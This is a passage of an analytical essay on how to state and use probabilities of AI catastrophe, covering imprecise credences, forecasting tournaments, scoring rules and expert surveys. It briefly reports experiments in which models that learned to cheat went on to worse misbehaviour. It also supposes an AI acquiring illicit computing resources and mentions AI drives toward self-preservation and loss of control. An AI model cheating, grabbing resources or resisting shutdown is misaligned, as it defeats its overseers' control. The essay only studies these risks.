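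A spread like this covers only the uncertainty that the models include. The latest evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

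A range can also hide the fact that a forecast depends on a condition. Axios quotes Paul Christiano as expecting permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% in that case and 10% otherwise. She might report 10–80%, but she has a definite estimate for each case, and stating both would tell people much more. A LessWrong commenter discussing Leike's figure asked forecasters to do this by picking a factor that matters and giving one probability with it and another without it.

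### Sets of probabilities

None of the three published ranges is clearly an imprecise credence, then. But philosophers have worked out in detail what it would be to have one. They represent the person's opinion by a set of probability functions. Each function assigns every claim a number from 0 to 1 and obeys the usual rules, so that a claim and its negation sum to 1. If C is the set, then for any claim A

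lower probability of A = the smallest value of P(A) among the functions P in C,

upper probability of A = the largest value of P(A) among the functions P in C.

If there is no smallest or largest value, the lower or upper probability is the corresponding limit. The range people quote runs from the lower probability to the upper one. When evidence arrives, the person updates each function in the ordinary way. She regards A as more likely than B only if every function gives A a higher probability than B.

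The set therefore contains more information than the range. Suppose a person's probability of extinction runs from 1% to 20%, and every function in her set makes permanent disempowerment twice as likely as extinction. Her range for disempowerment is 2–40%. The two ranges overlap a great deal, but she has no doubt that disempowerment is more likely. Her range for catastrophe, meaning one or the other, is 3–60%.

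*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to read a range of probabilities. An evaluator who doesn't feel justified in saying that an AI model has a 40% chance of giving inaccurate information might say that the chance is between 25% and 50%. The range describes her own beliefs. She considers the error at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

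The philosopher James Joyce defended imprecise credences in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), and Seamus Bradley sets out the case for them in "Imprecise Probabilities" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Both rely on the contrast between a coin known to be fair and a coin one knows nothing about. Scott Alexander gives heads 50% in both cases, which defenders of imprecise credences think ignores the difference between them. They give heads exactly 50% for the fair coin, but for the unknown coin their credence may be a range as wide as 0 to 100%.

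The precise Bayesian, who holds that a rational person's credences are single numbers, can reply that the difference appears in how each credence would change, as it did with the minted coin and the bent one. That is true, but she gets this result by spreading her credence over the possible biases, and that spread is a definite opinion. If she treats every bias as equally likely, she is exactly 10% sure that the coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 50%. She knows nothing about the coin that would justify that figure.

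A single number also requires fine comparisons. Someone whose credence in AI catastrophe is exactly 20% must consider it less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 21 of the 100 balls are red, and more likely than drawing one if only 19 are. Few people who say "20%" hold opinions that fine. With an imprecise credence, they can be sure that catastrophe is likelier than drawing the only red ball among a thousand, yet have no view on how it compares with the draws from the urns with 19 and 21 red balls.

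The range view also avoids the paradoxes of indifference. In the unseen book example, red, black and blue each got a probability of one half, which adds up to more than 1. With an imprecise credence, each colour can have a range from 0 to 100% without contradiction, because the three probabilities never sum to more than 1 within any single function. Similarly, if catastrophe is split into extinction and disempowerment, all three claims still get 0 to 100%, much as Norton's state of complete ignorance treats them all alike. Of the views that start from ignorance, only this one gives an answer that doesn't depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

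### Starting from 0 to 100%

A person who starts with a range of 0 to 100% may never leave it, a problem philosophers call inertia. Suppose she admits every Beta(*a*, *b*) prior in the earlier calculation about harmless inventions. Evidence barely changes the probabilities that some of these priors give. Under Beta(1,000,000, 1), the probability that the next invention is harmful is still 99.99% after a hundred harmless ones. However many harmless inventions she sees, some priors will still give a probability near 100% and others a probability near 0, so her range stays at 0 to 100%.

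She can learn if she leaves out the stubborn priors. The statistician Peter Walley proposed fixing the sum *a* + *b* at some number *s*, which measures how much evidence it takes to change a prior, and admitting every prior with that sum. The range for the first case is still 0 to 100%. After *n* harmless inventions it runs from 0 to *s*/(*n* + *s*):

| Value of *s* | No inventions yet | After 7 harmless ones | After 100 harmless ones |
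|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–100% | 0–22% | 0–2% |
| 20 | 0–100% | 0–74% | 0–17% |

This is an improvement, because she begins with no opinion and ends with a fairly narrow one. But she can't derive the value of *s* from ignorance, and changing that value can move the upper limit from 2% to 17%.

Complete ignorance leads to a range of 0 to 100%, and a person needs reasons to report anything narrower. A range of 10–90% makes two substantial claims, that the probability is at least 10% and that it is at most 90%, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. Anyone who moves from 50% to 10–90% because nobody knows how AI will turn out still has to explain what the many surveyed researchers who answered below 10% got wrong.

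In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list the possible disasters from advanced AI, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. This is a problem for sets of probability functions too, because every function in the set assigns numbers to the same list of events. Adding an entry for "anything else" still requires saying something about its probability.

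They propose lengthening the list by having one team write detailed stories of disasters that have never happened, while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The US government already asks insurers for something similar. In 2024 it had them estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Suppose underwriters gave the AI disasters anyone had thought of a combined probability of 4%, and all anyone could say about the rest was that they add at most another 15 percentage points. The range would be 4–19%, with the lower end based on the stories. The upper end would still depend on a judgement about disasters nobody has imagined.

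### Evidence that widens the range

Evidence sometimes widens a range of probabilities that people would expect it to narrow. Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation, and Roger White used an example of it to argue against imprecise credences in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010).

A woman has no idea whether a certain Victorian mayor owned a dog, but her friend knows. He makes two labels, "dog" and "no dog", and covers the heads side of a fair coin with the true one and the tails side with the false one. He then tosses the coin in front of her, and it lands with "dog" facing up.

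Before the toss, her credence in heads was exactly 50%, and her credence in the dog ran from 0 to 100%. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the mayor owned a dog, so the two credences have to match. To see what happens, take one function from her set and let *x* be the probability it gives the dog. The label "dog" shows if the coin lands heads and there was a dog, or if it lands tails and there wasn't, so

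P(heads | "dog" shows) = (½ × *x*) / (½ × *x* + ½ × (1 − *x*)) = *x*.

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, her credence in heads goes from exactly 50% to the whole range. If "no dog" had shown, each function would have given heads a probability of 1 − *x*, which covers the same range. She knew before the toss that her credence would spread out this way whichever label came up.

White finds this absurd. The coin is fair, she has learned nothing about the dog, and yet she has lost her opinion about the coin. He thinks she should keep 50% for heads and therefore adopt 50% for the dog as well.

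Joyce accepts the dilation. It seems less strange if we replace the woman with a crowd of people who all agree that the coin is fair but have different opinions about the mayor. Those who are nearly sure he had a dog will take the label "dog" as strong evidence of heads, and those who are nearly sure he didn't will take it as strong evidence of tails. They agreed about the coin before the toss and disagree after it, though each has reasoned correctly. If the woman can't choose between their opinions about the mayor, she can't choose between their opinions about this toss either. White's alternative also requires her to give a 50% probability to the mayor having had a dog, which is the same use of indifference that caused the trouble with the book.

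Dilation could easily happen with AI. A frightening incident might make catastrophe less likely if governments respond with strict rules, and more likely if they don't. A person might put the risk at 30% before the incident and have no opinion about how governments will respond. Afterwards her estimate could widen to 10–60%. She learned a great deal from the incident, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how governments respond, which she can't predict.

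### Whether present evidence favours either side

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that this problem is so severe for AI that no single number can be right, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same figure from the evidence. The probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, although nobody has seen such an impact, because astronomers keep measuring orbits and the measurements bring everyone's estimates closer together.

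The essay contrasts two frameworks for thinking about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which a cult welcomes an approaching asteroid because it might bring immortality. The essayist treats each framework as a programming language in which some futures take little code to describe and others take a lot. A standard rule in the theory of computation gives shorter descriptions higher priors, halving the prior for each extra bit of length.

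Both frameworks fit everything that has happened so far, because a world heading for catastrophe looks the same as one heading for safety until they diverge. The evidence therefore barely changes the odds, and anyone who started with a high probability keeps it. Averaging over many models doesn't remove this dependence on the starting probability if changing the language the models are written in makes the dangerous ones shorter as a group and the safe ones longer.

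Suppose the dangerous models together imply an 80% chance of catastrophe and the safe ones a 2% chance. In a language that makes the dangerous models three bits shorter, they get odds of 8:1, and the overall probability is

8/9 × 0.80 + 1/9 × 0.02 ≈ 71%.

In a language that makes the safe models three bits shorter, the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. A ten-bit advantage makes it 79.9% or 2.1%, depending on which group has it, and that range covers almost the whole distance between the two groups. The length of the program needed to translate one language into the other limits the disagreement, so the essayist doesn't think all numbers are equally good.

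New evidence may not help either. If an AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software, one framework counts this as a sign that abilities are outrunning control, and the other as a warning that will wake up governments. The first estimate rises and the second falls. (A person who took both frameworks seriously would see her range dilate.)

A commenter on the essay imagined intelligent aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. They see a moon-sized one heading straight for them, and they can work out from physics that it will probably kill them. The commenter said that people who argue about AI likewise constantly appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, and that an ideal reasoner could learn enough from those facts that her starting point would hardly matter. The essayist replied that the aliens know how meteors work, whereas with AI the mechanism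 is what people dispute. Even a huge amount of evidence can't help us choose between two models that predict all of it equally well.

The essayist is right that evidence can change the odds between two models only if they give it different probabilities. But the essay assumes that the models make the same predictions about the present, and the people in this dispute make different ones. Belrose and Pope expect training to generalise in benign ways, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it not to. Experiments such as Anthropic's, in which AI models that had learned to cheat went on to worse misbehaviour, bear on who is right. If one side had given such a result a probability of 80% and the other 40%, the result would double the odds in favour of the first side. Ten independent results of that strength would multiply the odds by 1,024, which would cancel a ten-bit advantage for the other side.

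The losing side could revise its model afterwards to fit the results. The essayist suggests that something like this is always possible, because the same account of the past can be combined with a safe or a catastrophic future. However, a model that needs a special clause for each surprise becomes longer, which lowers its prior under the essay's own rule. The theory that gravity holds until next March and then stops also fits every observation astronomers have made, but nobody considers asteroid impact forecasts arbitrary because of it. People agree much less about which continuation is natural for AI than for asteroids. That is a good reason for wide ranges, but further research could reduce the disagreement.

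The essay also says that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. This holds only for models that predict a thousand years without catastrophe. A model that gives catastrophe a 1% chance every year implies about a 0.004% chance of avoiding one for a thousand years, so a thousand safe years would be very strong evidence against it. Bostrom is a poor example of someone with a rival estimate, as the essay admits in a footnote, because his paper takes the probability of catastrophe as an input and considers values from 1% to 99%.

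The essay's second argument concerns the definition of "doom." If it means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm it, since people might always recover later. A program that classifies simulated futures has to stop at some point, so it will get some of them wrong. The essayist argues that each halving of the error requires at least one more bit of instructions that neither data nor computation can provide. Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking a question with a date, such as whether anybody will be alive in 2100. A program could answer that by stopping in 2100.

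As a remedy, the essayist recommends that the two sides name a precursor, an observable event that has to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. They would agree beforehand which way the event should move their estimates. Even its absence would then be informative, because the two sides would have given the event different probabilities.

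The AI Futures Project's change of mind in November shows how well this can work. Its forecasters had published a probability for how much AI would speed up research by that month, METR's figure was far higher than they expected, and all of them moved their forecasts earlier. But those forecasts were about when powerful AI will arrive. A useful precursor of catastrophe is harder to find, because the sides must first agree on how a catastrophe would happen, and some precursors might leave little time to act. An AI that had already stolen $100 million of computing power is one example.

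### What a range adds to a number

A precise Bayesian can accept much of this and still keep her single number. In her view, a range reflects how little evidence she has and how far new findings could move her probability, and she can report both alongside the probability itself. "20%, on weak evidence, and I could easily be at 5% or 50% in two years" is more informative than "5–50%" because it also gives her current probability.

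Wilson and colleagues describe some consensus among risk analysts for a similar practice, which is to pair a probability with a judgement of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. Weak knowledge doesn't imply a poor assessment, because a careful assessment of a subject with hardly any data may be better than one that has plenty of data but leaves its assumptions unstated. Most published estimates of AI catastrophe, including those at either extreme, would count as resting on weak knowledge.

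A defender of imprecision will ask where the 20% comes from. If a person's evidence doesn't favour 20% over 15% or 30%, the number is arbitrary, even with a note that the evidence is weak. Christiano admits that his answer varies from day to day, which suggests that he has no stable number to report. But a range has two arbitrary numbers instead of one, since someone who says "10–90%" has no better reason to stop at 10% than at 8% or 12%. She could reply that the ends are vague too, which is probably true, but then she can't state her range exactly either.

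## The view that no such estimate should guide policy, and the evidence from forecasters

If the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number, governments might do better to use neither. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who deny that AI catastrophe has a reference class, argued for this in 2024 in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify. They don't object to academics forecasting AI catastrophe, or to companies consulting such forecasts privately.

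The argument starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who wants to ban the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and modify them, owes an explanation to the people who would lose from the ban. If her reason is a 10% chance of extinction, she has to explain where the 10% comes from.

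### Where a number could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: past cases, theory and the forecaster's own judgement. They think all three fail for AI.

Past cases are a very good basis for estimating probabilities for coin tosses and a good enough one for car insurance, where an estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer looks at. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps us predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

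Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Researchers have no equivalent for AI. Some estimate the computing power AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, but even if they were right, we still wouldn't know whether people would stay in control.

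The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also suspect that these estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they don't measure the bias, and there are also pressures towards low estimates. For example, people whose salaries depend on building AI have a motive to think it safe.

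Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case that people misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. Even professionals misread these estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, which is narrower than what he said.

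The claim that past cases tell us nothing is too strong, since the record of harmless inventions matters to anyone who thinks AI resembles them. Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued that it does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They may be right, but grouping AI with electricity is itself a choice of reference class.

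### Yudkowsky's complaint and "Not Even Wrong"

Eliezer Yudkowsky also wants people to stop using p(doom), although he is nearly certain of catastrophe. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his five reasons:

- The useful figure is the chance of doom given a particular course of action.
- People with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
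- The intuitions behind the number are rough, and forcing them into that form may distort them.
- Most people have never had the training in calibration that they would need to give a meaningful answer.
- The number works socially like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the facts without pressure.

The first reason is a good one, but it is a reason to give more probabilities. Suppose an official puts the risk at 40% without a licensing law and 10% with it, and thinks the law has an even chance of passing. Her overall estimate is 25%. A colleague who thinks the law would make no difference might also say 25%, and their overall estimates wouldn't show that they disagree about the law.

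Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters pointed out that this question doesn't specify whose policy it means, and that few policies guarantee anything. One compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. Another thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving an estimate, since anyone choosing between ways to prevent a takeover has to judge how much each would lower its probability.

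Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* objects instead that nothing could ever show a p(doom) to be mistaken. It contrasts such estimates with those of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could redo his sums, and the next year's records would have exposed a large error. But someone with a p(doom) of 30% has allowed both for catastrophe and for its absence. The essayist adds that nothing could settle a disagreement between someone whose estimate is 95% and someone whose estimate is 50%.

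No single outcome can refute a 30% chance of rain either, but it can favour one forecaster over another. Suppose the two people give 95% and 50% to extinction by 2100, and humanity is still here in 2101. The first gave survival a 5% chance and the second gave it 50%, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of ten. The essayist is therefore wrong about forecasts with a date, but right that this test is no help now. A forecaster's record on other questions would have to be used instead.

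### Whether a track record can expose exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could do this for rare events, and they support the claim with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

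The number of forecasts needed to show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks depends on the scoring rule, the formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. Narayanan and Kapoor get about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They get about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome. They conclude that exaggerating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

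However, in this comparison F and G forecast different events. F might then score worse than G just because F's events happened to be harder to predict, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for that luck to average out. In a tournament, forecasters answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of them, so any difference in their scores comes from the other 1%.

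The calculation below isn't in their essay, but apart from the shared questions it keeps all their assumptions. Let ε = 0.01 be G's minimum, and take a question whose true probability *p* is below it. F's lead over G on that question is

ln(*p*/ε) if the event happens, which is negative,

ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) ≈ ε − *p* if it doesn't.

If we weight these by *p* and 1 − *p* and average over all values of *p* from 0 to ε, the mean lead is about ε/4. The variance is also about ε/4, and nearly all of it comes from the few occasions when the event happens. Only a fraction ε of all questions are of this kind, so the mean and the variance over all questions are both about ε²/4.

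After *N* questions, F's expected total lead is *N*ε²/4, with a standard deviation of √*N* × ε/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

*N*ε²/4 = 1.645 × √*N* × ε/2, so *N* = (2 × 1.645/ε)² ≈ 108,000.

If every question has a true probability below 1%, none of them is wasted, and the condition becomes

*N*ε/4 = 1.645 × √(*N*ε/4), so *N* = 4 × 1.645²/ε ≈ 1,080.

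The same steps work for the Brier score:

| Scoring rule | Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions | Same questions, all below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100,000,000 | About 110,000 | About 1,100 |
| Brier | About 1,000,000,000,000 | About 80,000 | About 800 |

The new figures are based on a bell curve for F's total lead. The true distribution is somewhat lopsided, because F loses a lot at once when a rare event happens, and correcting for this raises the figures by a little more than a quarter. Including the constant factors that Narayanan and Kapoor left out would raise their figure from a hundred million to about two billion.

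A simpler case shows why so few questions can be enough. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, a rival gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. If the 1% figures were right, there was only a 5% chance that none would happen.

Collecting a hundred thousand questions is feasible. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Psychologists have also detected the tendency that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, with several studies cited in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* finding that people overestimate the probability of rare events.

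None of this produces a trustworthy p(doom). A test on a thousand rare events could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks, but it would be relevant to her forecast about AI only if AI catastrophe is also a small risk and she judges it the way she judges the others. So the obstacle is the lack of comparable cases, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor began, and their thought experiment adds little to that point.

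They also suggest that a forecaster who is unsure should report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens. But even under that rule, someone torn evenly between 1% and 9% gets the best expected score by reporting 5%, and they say themselves in a footnote that such rules reward the mean.

### The tournament of 2022

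The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to have forecasters reach an answer through debate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for forecasting well. Questions about outcomes by 2100 would not resolve in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

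These were the estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to close the gap. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In a later project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about AI worked on the question together. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

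Narayanan and Kapoor cite the spread of the estimates as proof that they have no basis. Like the 2023 survey, the tournament counts against the moderate view, because most of the AI experts and at least three quarters of the superforecasters still gave estimates below 10% after months of thought.

Before the tournament began, its organisers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run questions that stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

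Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across four such benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. But both groups had overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got.

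The two groups were about equally accurate overall. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that anyone who insists on using such numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend, though taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, so the tournament gives little reason to trust either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate. A tournament with 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities such as the price of hydrogen, could hardly have provided stronger evidence.

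### What forecasters expect now

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank as a technology of the decade and electricity as one of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the most common answer among superforecasters moved from "decade" to "century". In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

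Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly because techniques that work in other fields keep producing underestimates of AI progress. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. That summer, top forecasters had given a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of the year.

Whether this matters for catastrophe depends on how the forecasters connect speed with danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate figures for two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The event is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and these are the median experts' probabilities:

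| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who accepts the figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 25% chance, with slow progress as the only alternative, should put the risk at 4%. If she has underestimated AI and the chance of rapid progress is really 75%, she should put the risk at 8%. Correcting her mistake doubles her estimate but still leaves it below the moderate band. Even if rapid progress were certain, the median expert's estimate would only reach the bottom of that band, and it is for an event much less extreme than extinction. However, people who keep misjudging how fast AI will improve may also misjudge how dangerous it will be.

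### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

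The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. About 63% of the sample knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that discussions of safety should begin with the basic concepts.

Worried people have more reason to look up the concepts, so we can't safely infer that learning them makes people worried. Field contacted 1,090 people, and only about a tenth replied. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship. The safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar with technical machine learning than the other respondents, so each group could argue that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

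The survey suggests that a person's p(doom) partly reflects whether they expect advanced AI to behave like a tool or an agent. That question is more definite, and experiments can provide evidence about it, while asking people for their p(doom) again will not.

### Agreement among language models

Language models' estimates vary much less than experts' do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 models from 33 developers. The question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

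If the models had reached their answers independently, so much agreement would be impressive. But they learned from overlapping collections of text, which include the published estimates. The number of independent opinions that *n* equally good estimates are worth is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.5, 241 models are worth about two independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about ten.

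Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. The explanations for 18% of the models' answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and other answers may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Newer models' answers are closer together than those of older models, but they aren't higher. One might have expected the figures to change if they were based on an assessment of AI's growing abilities.

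The typical estimate rises from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which are usually the most capable. This rise is harder to explain as copying. Better models may understand the danger better, or they may just have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Kauk proposes withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer persists, which could help separate these explanations.

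An AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July 2026, and the institute now publishes risk forecasts from four leading models. In September, the models' median probability for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6%, with a range of 1.5% to 7.5%, compared with 2% from the human experts. But the models' forecasting record comes from questions that resolve quickly. As Alexander points out, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as people have, so skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to these risk forecasts.

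Human forecasters can also converge without learning anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2024 that later forecasters would anchor on the tournament's published medians, which might bring their estimates closer together.

### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use any estimate still has to allow or forbid the release of a powerful model. Suppose a ban would be justified only if the risk were above 2%. An official who allows the release because nobody knows the risk makes the same choice as one who is confident the risk is below 2%.

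Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that she may privately think the risk is 5% and still believe she has no right to restrict people because of a figure those people can reasonably reject. But then her decision is justified by the principle about freedom rather than by ignorance alone. The same principle also gives a reason for restrictions, because a company that releases a dangerous system exposes everyone to it, including people who reasonably reject the company's assurances.

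One reader of their essay asked how they could be so sure about inaction. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can support their claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk". They recommend policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. Without that second requirement, the lowest estimate in the range can be grounds for rejecting a policy, but the highest can't be grounds for requiring one.

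*Not Even Wrong*, the Cosmos Institute essay, offers more practical advice. Governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one, and the essay lists ways to do the same for AI: funding several approaches at once, acting when observable harms pass a threshold, starting with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and asking for results before spending more. These are sensible, and none requires a p(doom). But someone has to set the budget and the threshold, which is hard without some view of how likely the harm is. The cheap, reversible measures may also be too little if a loss of control would be sudden and permanent.

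In 2026 Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, suggested asking how society already turns subjective probabilities into numbers that institutions accept, instead of arguing about whether such probabilities are respectable. A single company doesn't go bankrupt often enough to have a bankruptcy rate, but investors guess at its chances, and their guesses become part of an exact share price that other people act on. Grace wants to find similar processes for guesses about extinction, though she leaves open what they would be.

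Markets are an awkward model, because investors lose money if they misjudge a bankruptcy, while nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would die out. Structured surveys are an alternative. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports one in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk by the Delphi method, where participants see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for at least some of the risks if business goes on as usual. However, they counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and surveys don't penalise anyone for being wrong.

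Insurance could supply that penalty for smaller disasters, because insurers who mispriced the risk would lose money and adjust. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Estimating the risk of extinction would require extrapolating from such events, as astronomers do from small asteroids to large ones, and Freitas-Groff's attempt to do this for AI fitted the data badly.

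## What happens when uncertain probabilities are multiplied and averaged

People often estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by splitting the question into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by averaging several estimates. Multiplying moderate probabilities can produce an extreme one, and the result of averaging depends heavily on the kind of average.

Suppose someone knows so little about AI that she gives 50% to every part of the question, whatever happens with the other parts. Her probability of catastrophe then depends on how the parts fit together:

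| What she believes | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe takes six steps, all of which must happen | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| Four independent safeguards protect people, and all must fail | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |
| Survival has four requirements, and people must meet them all | 1 − 0.5⁴ | 94% |

None of the three answers is moderate. She could apply her 50% to catastrophe as a whole, but then she can't also assign 50% to every part.

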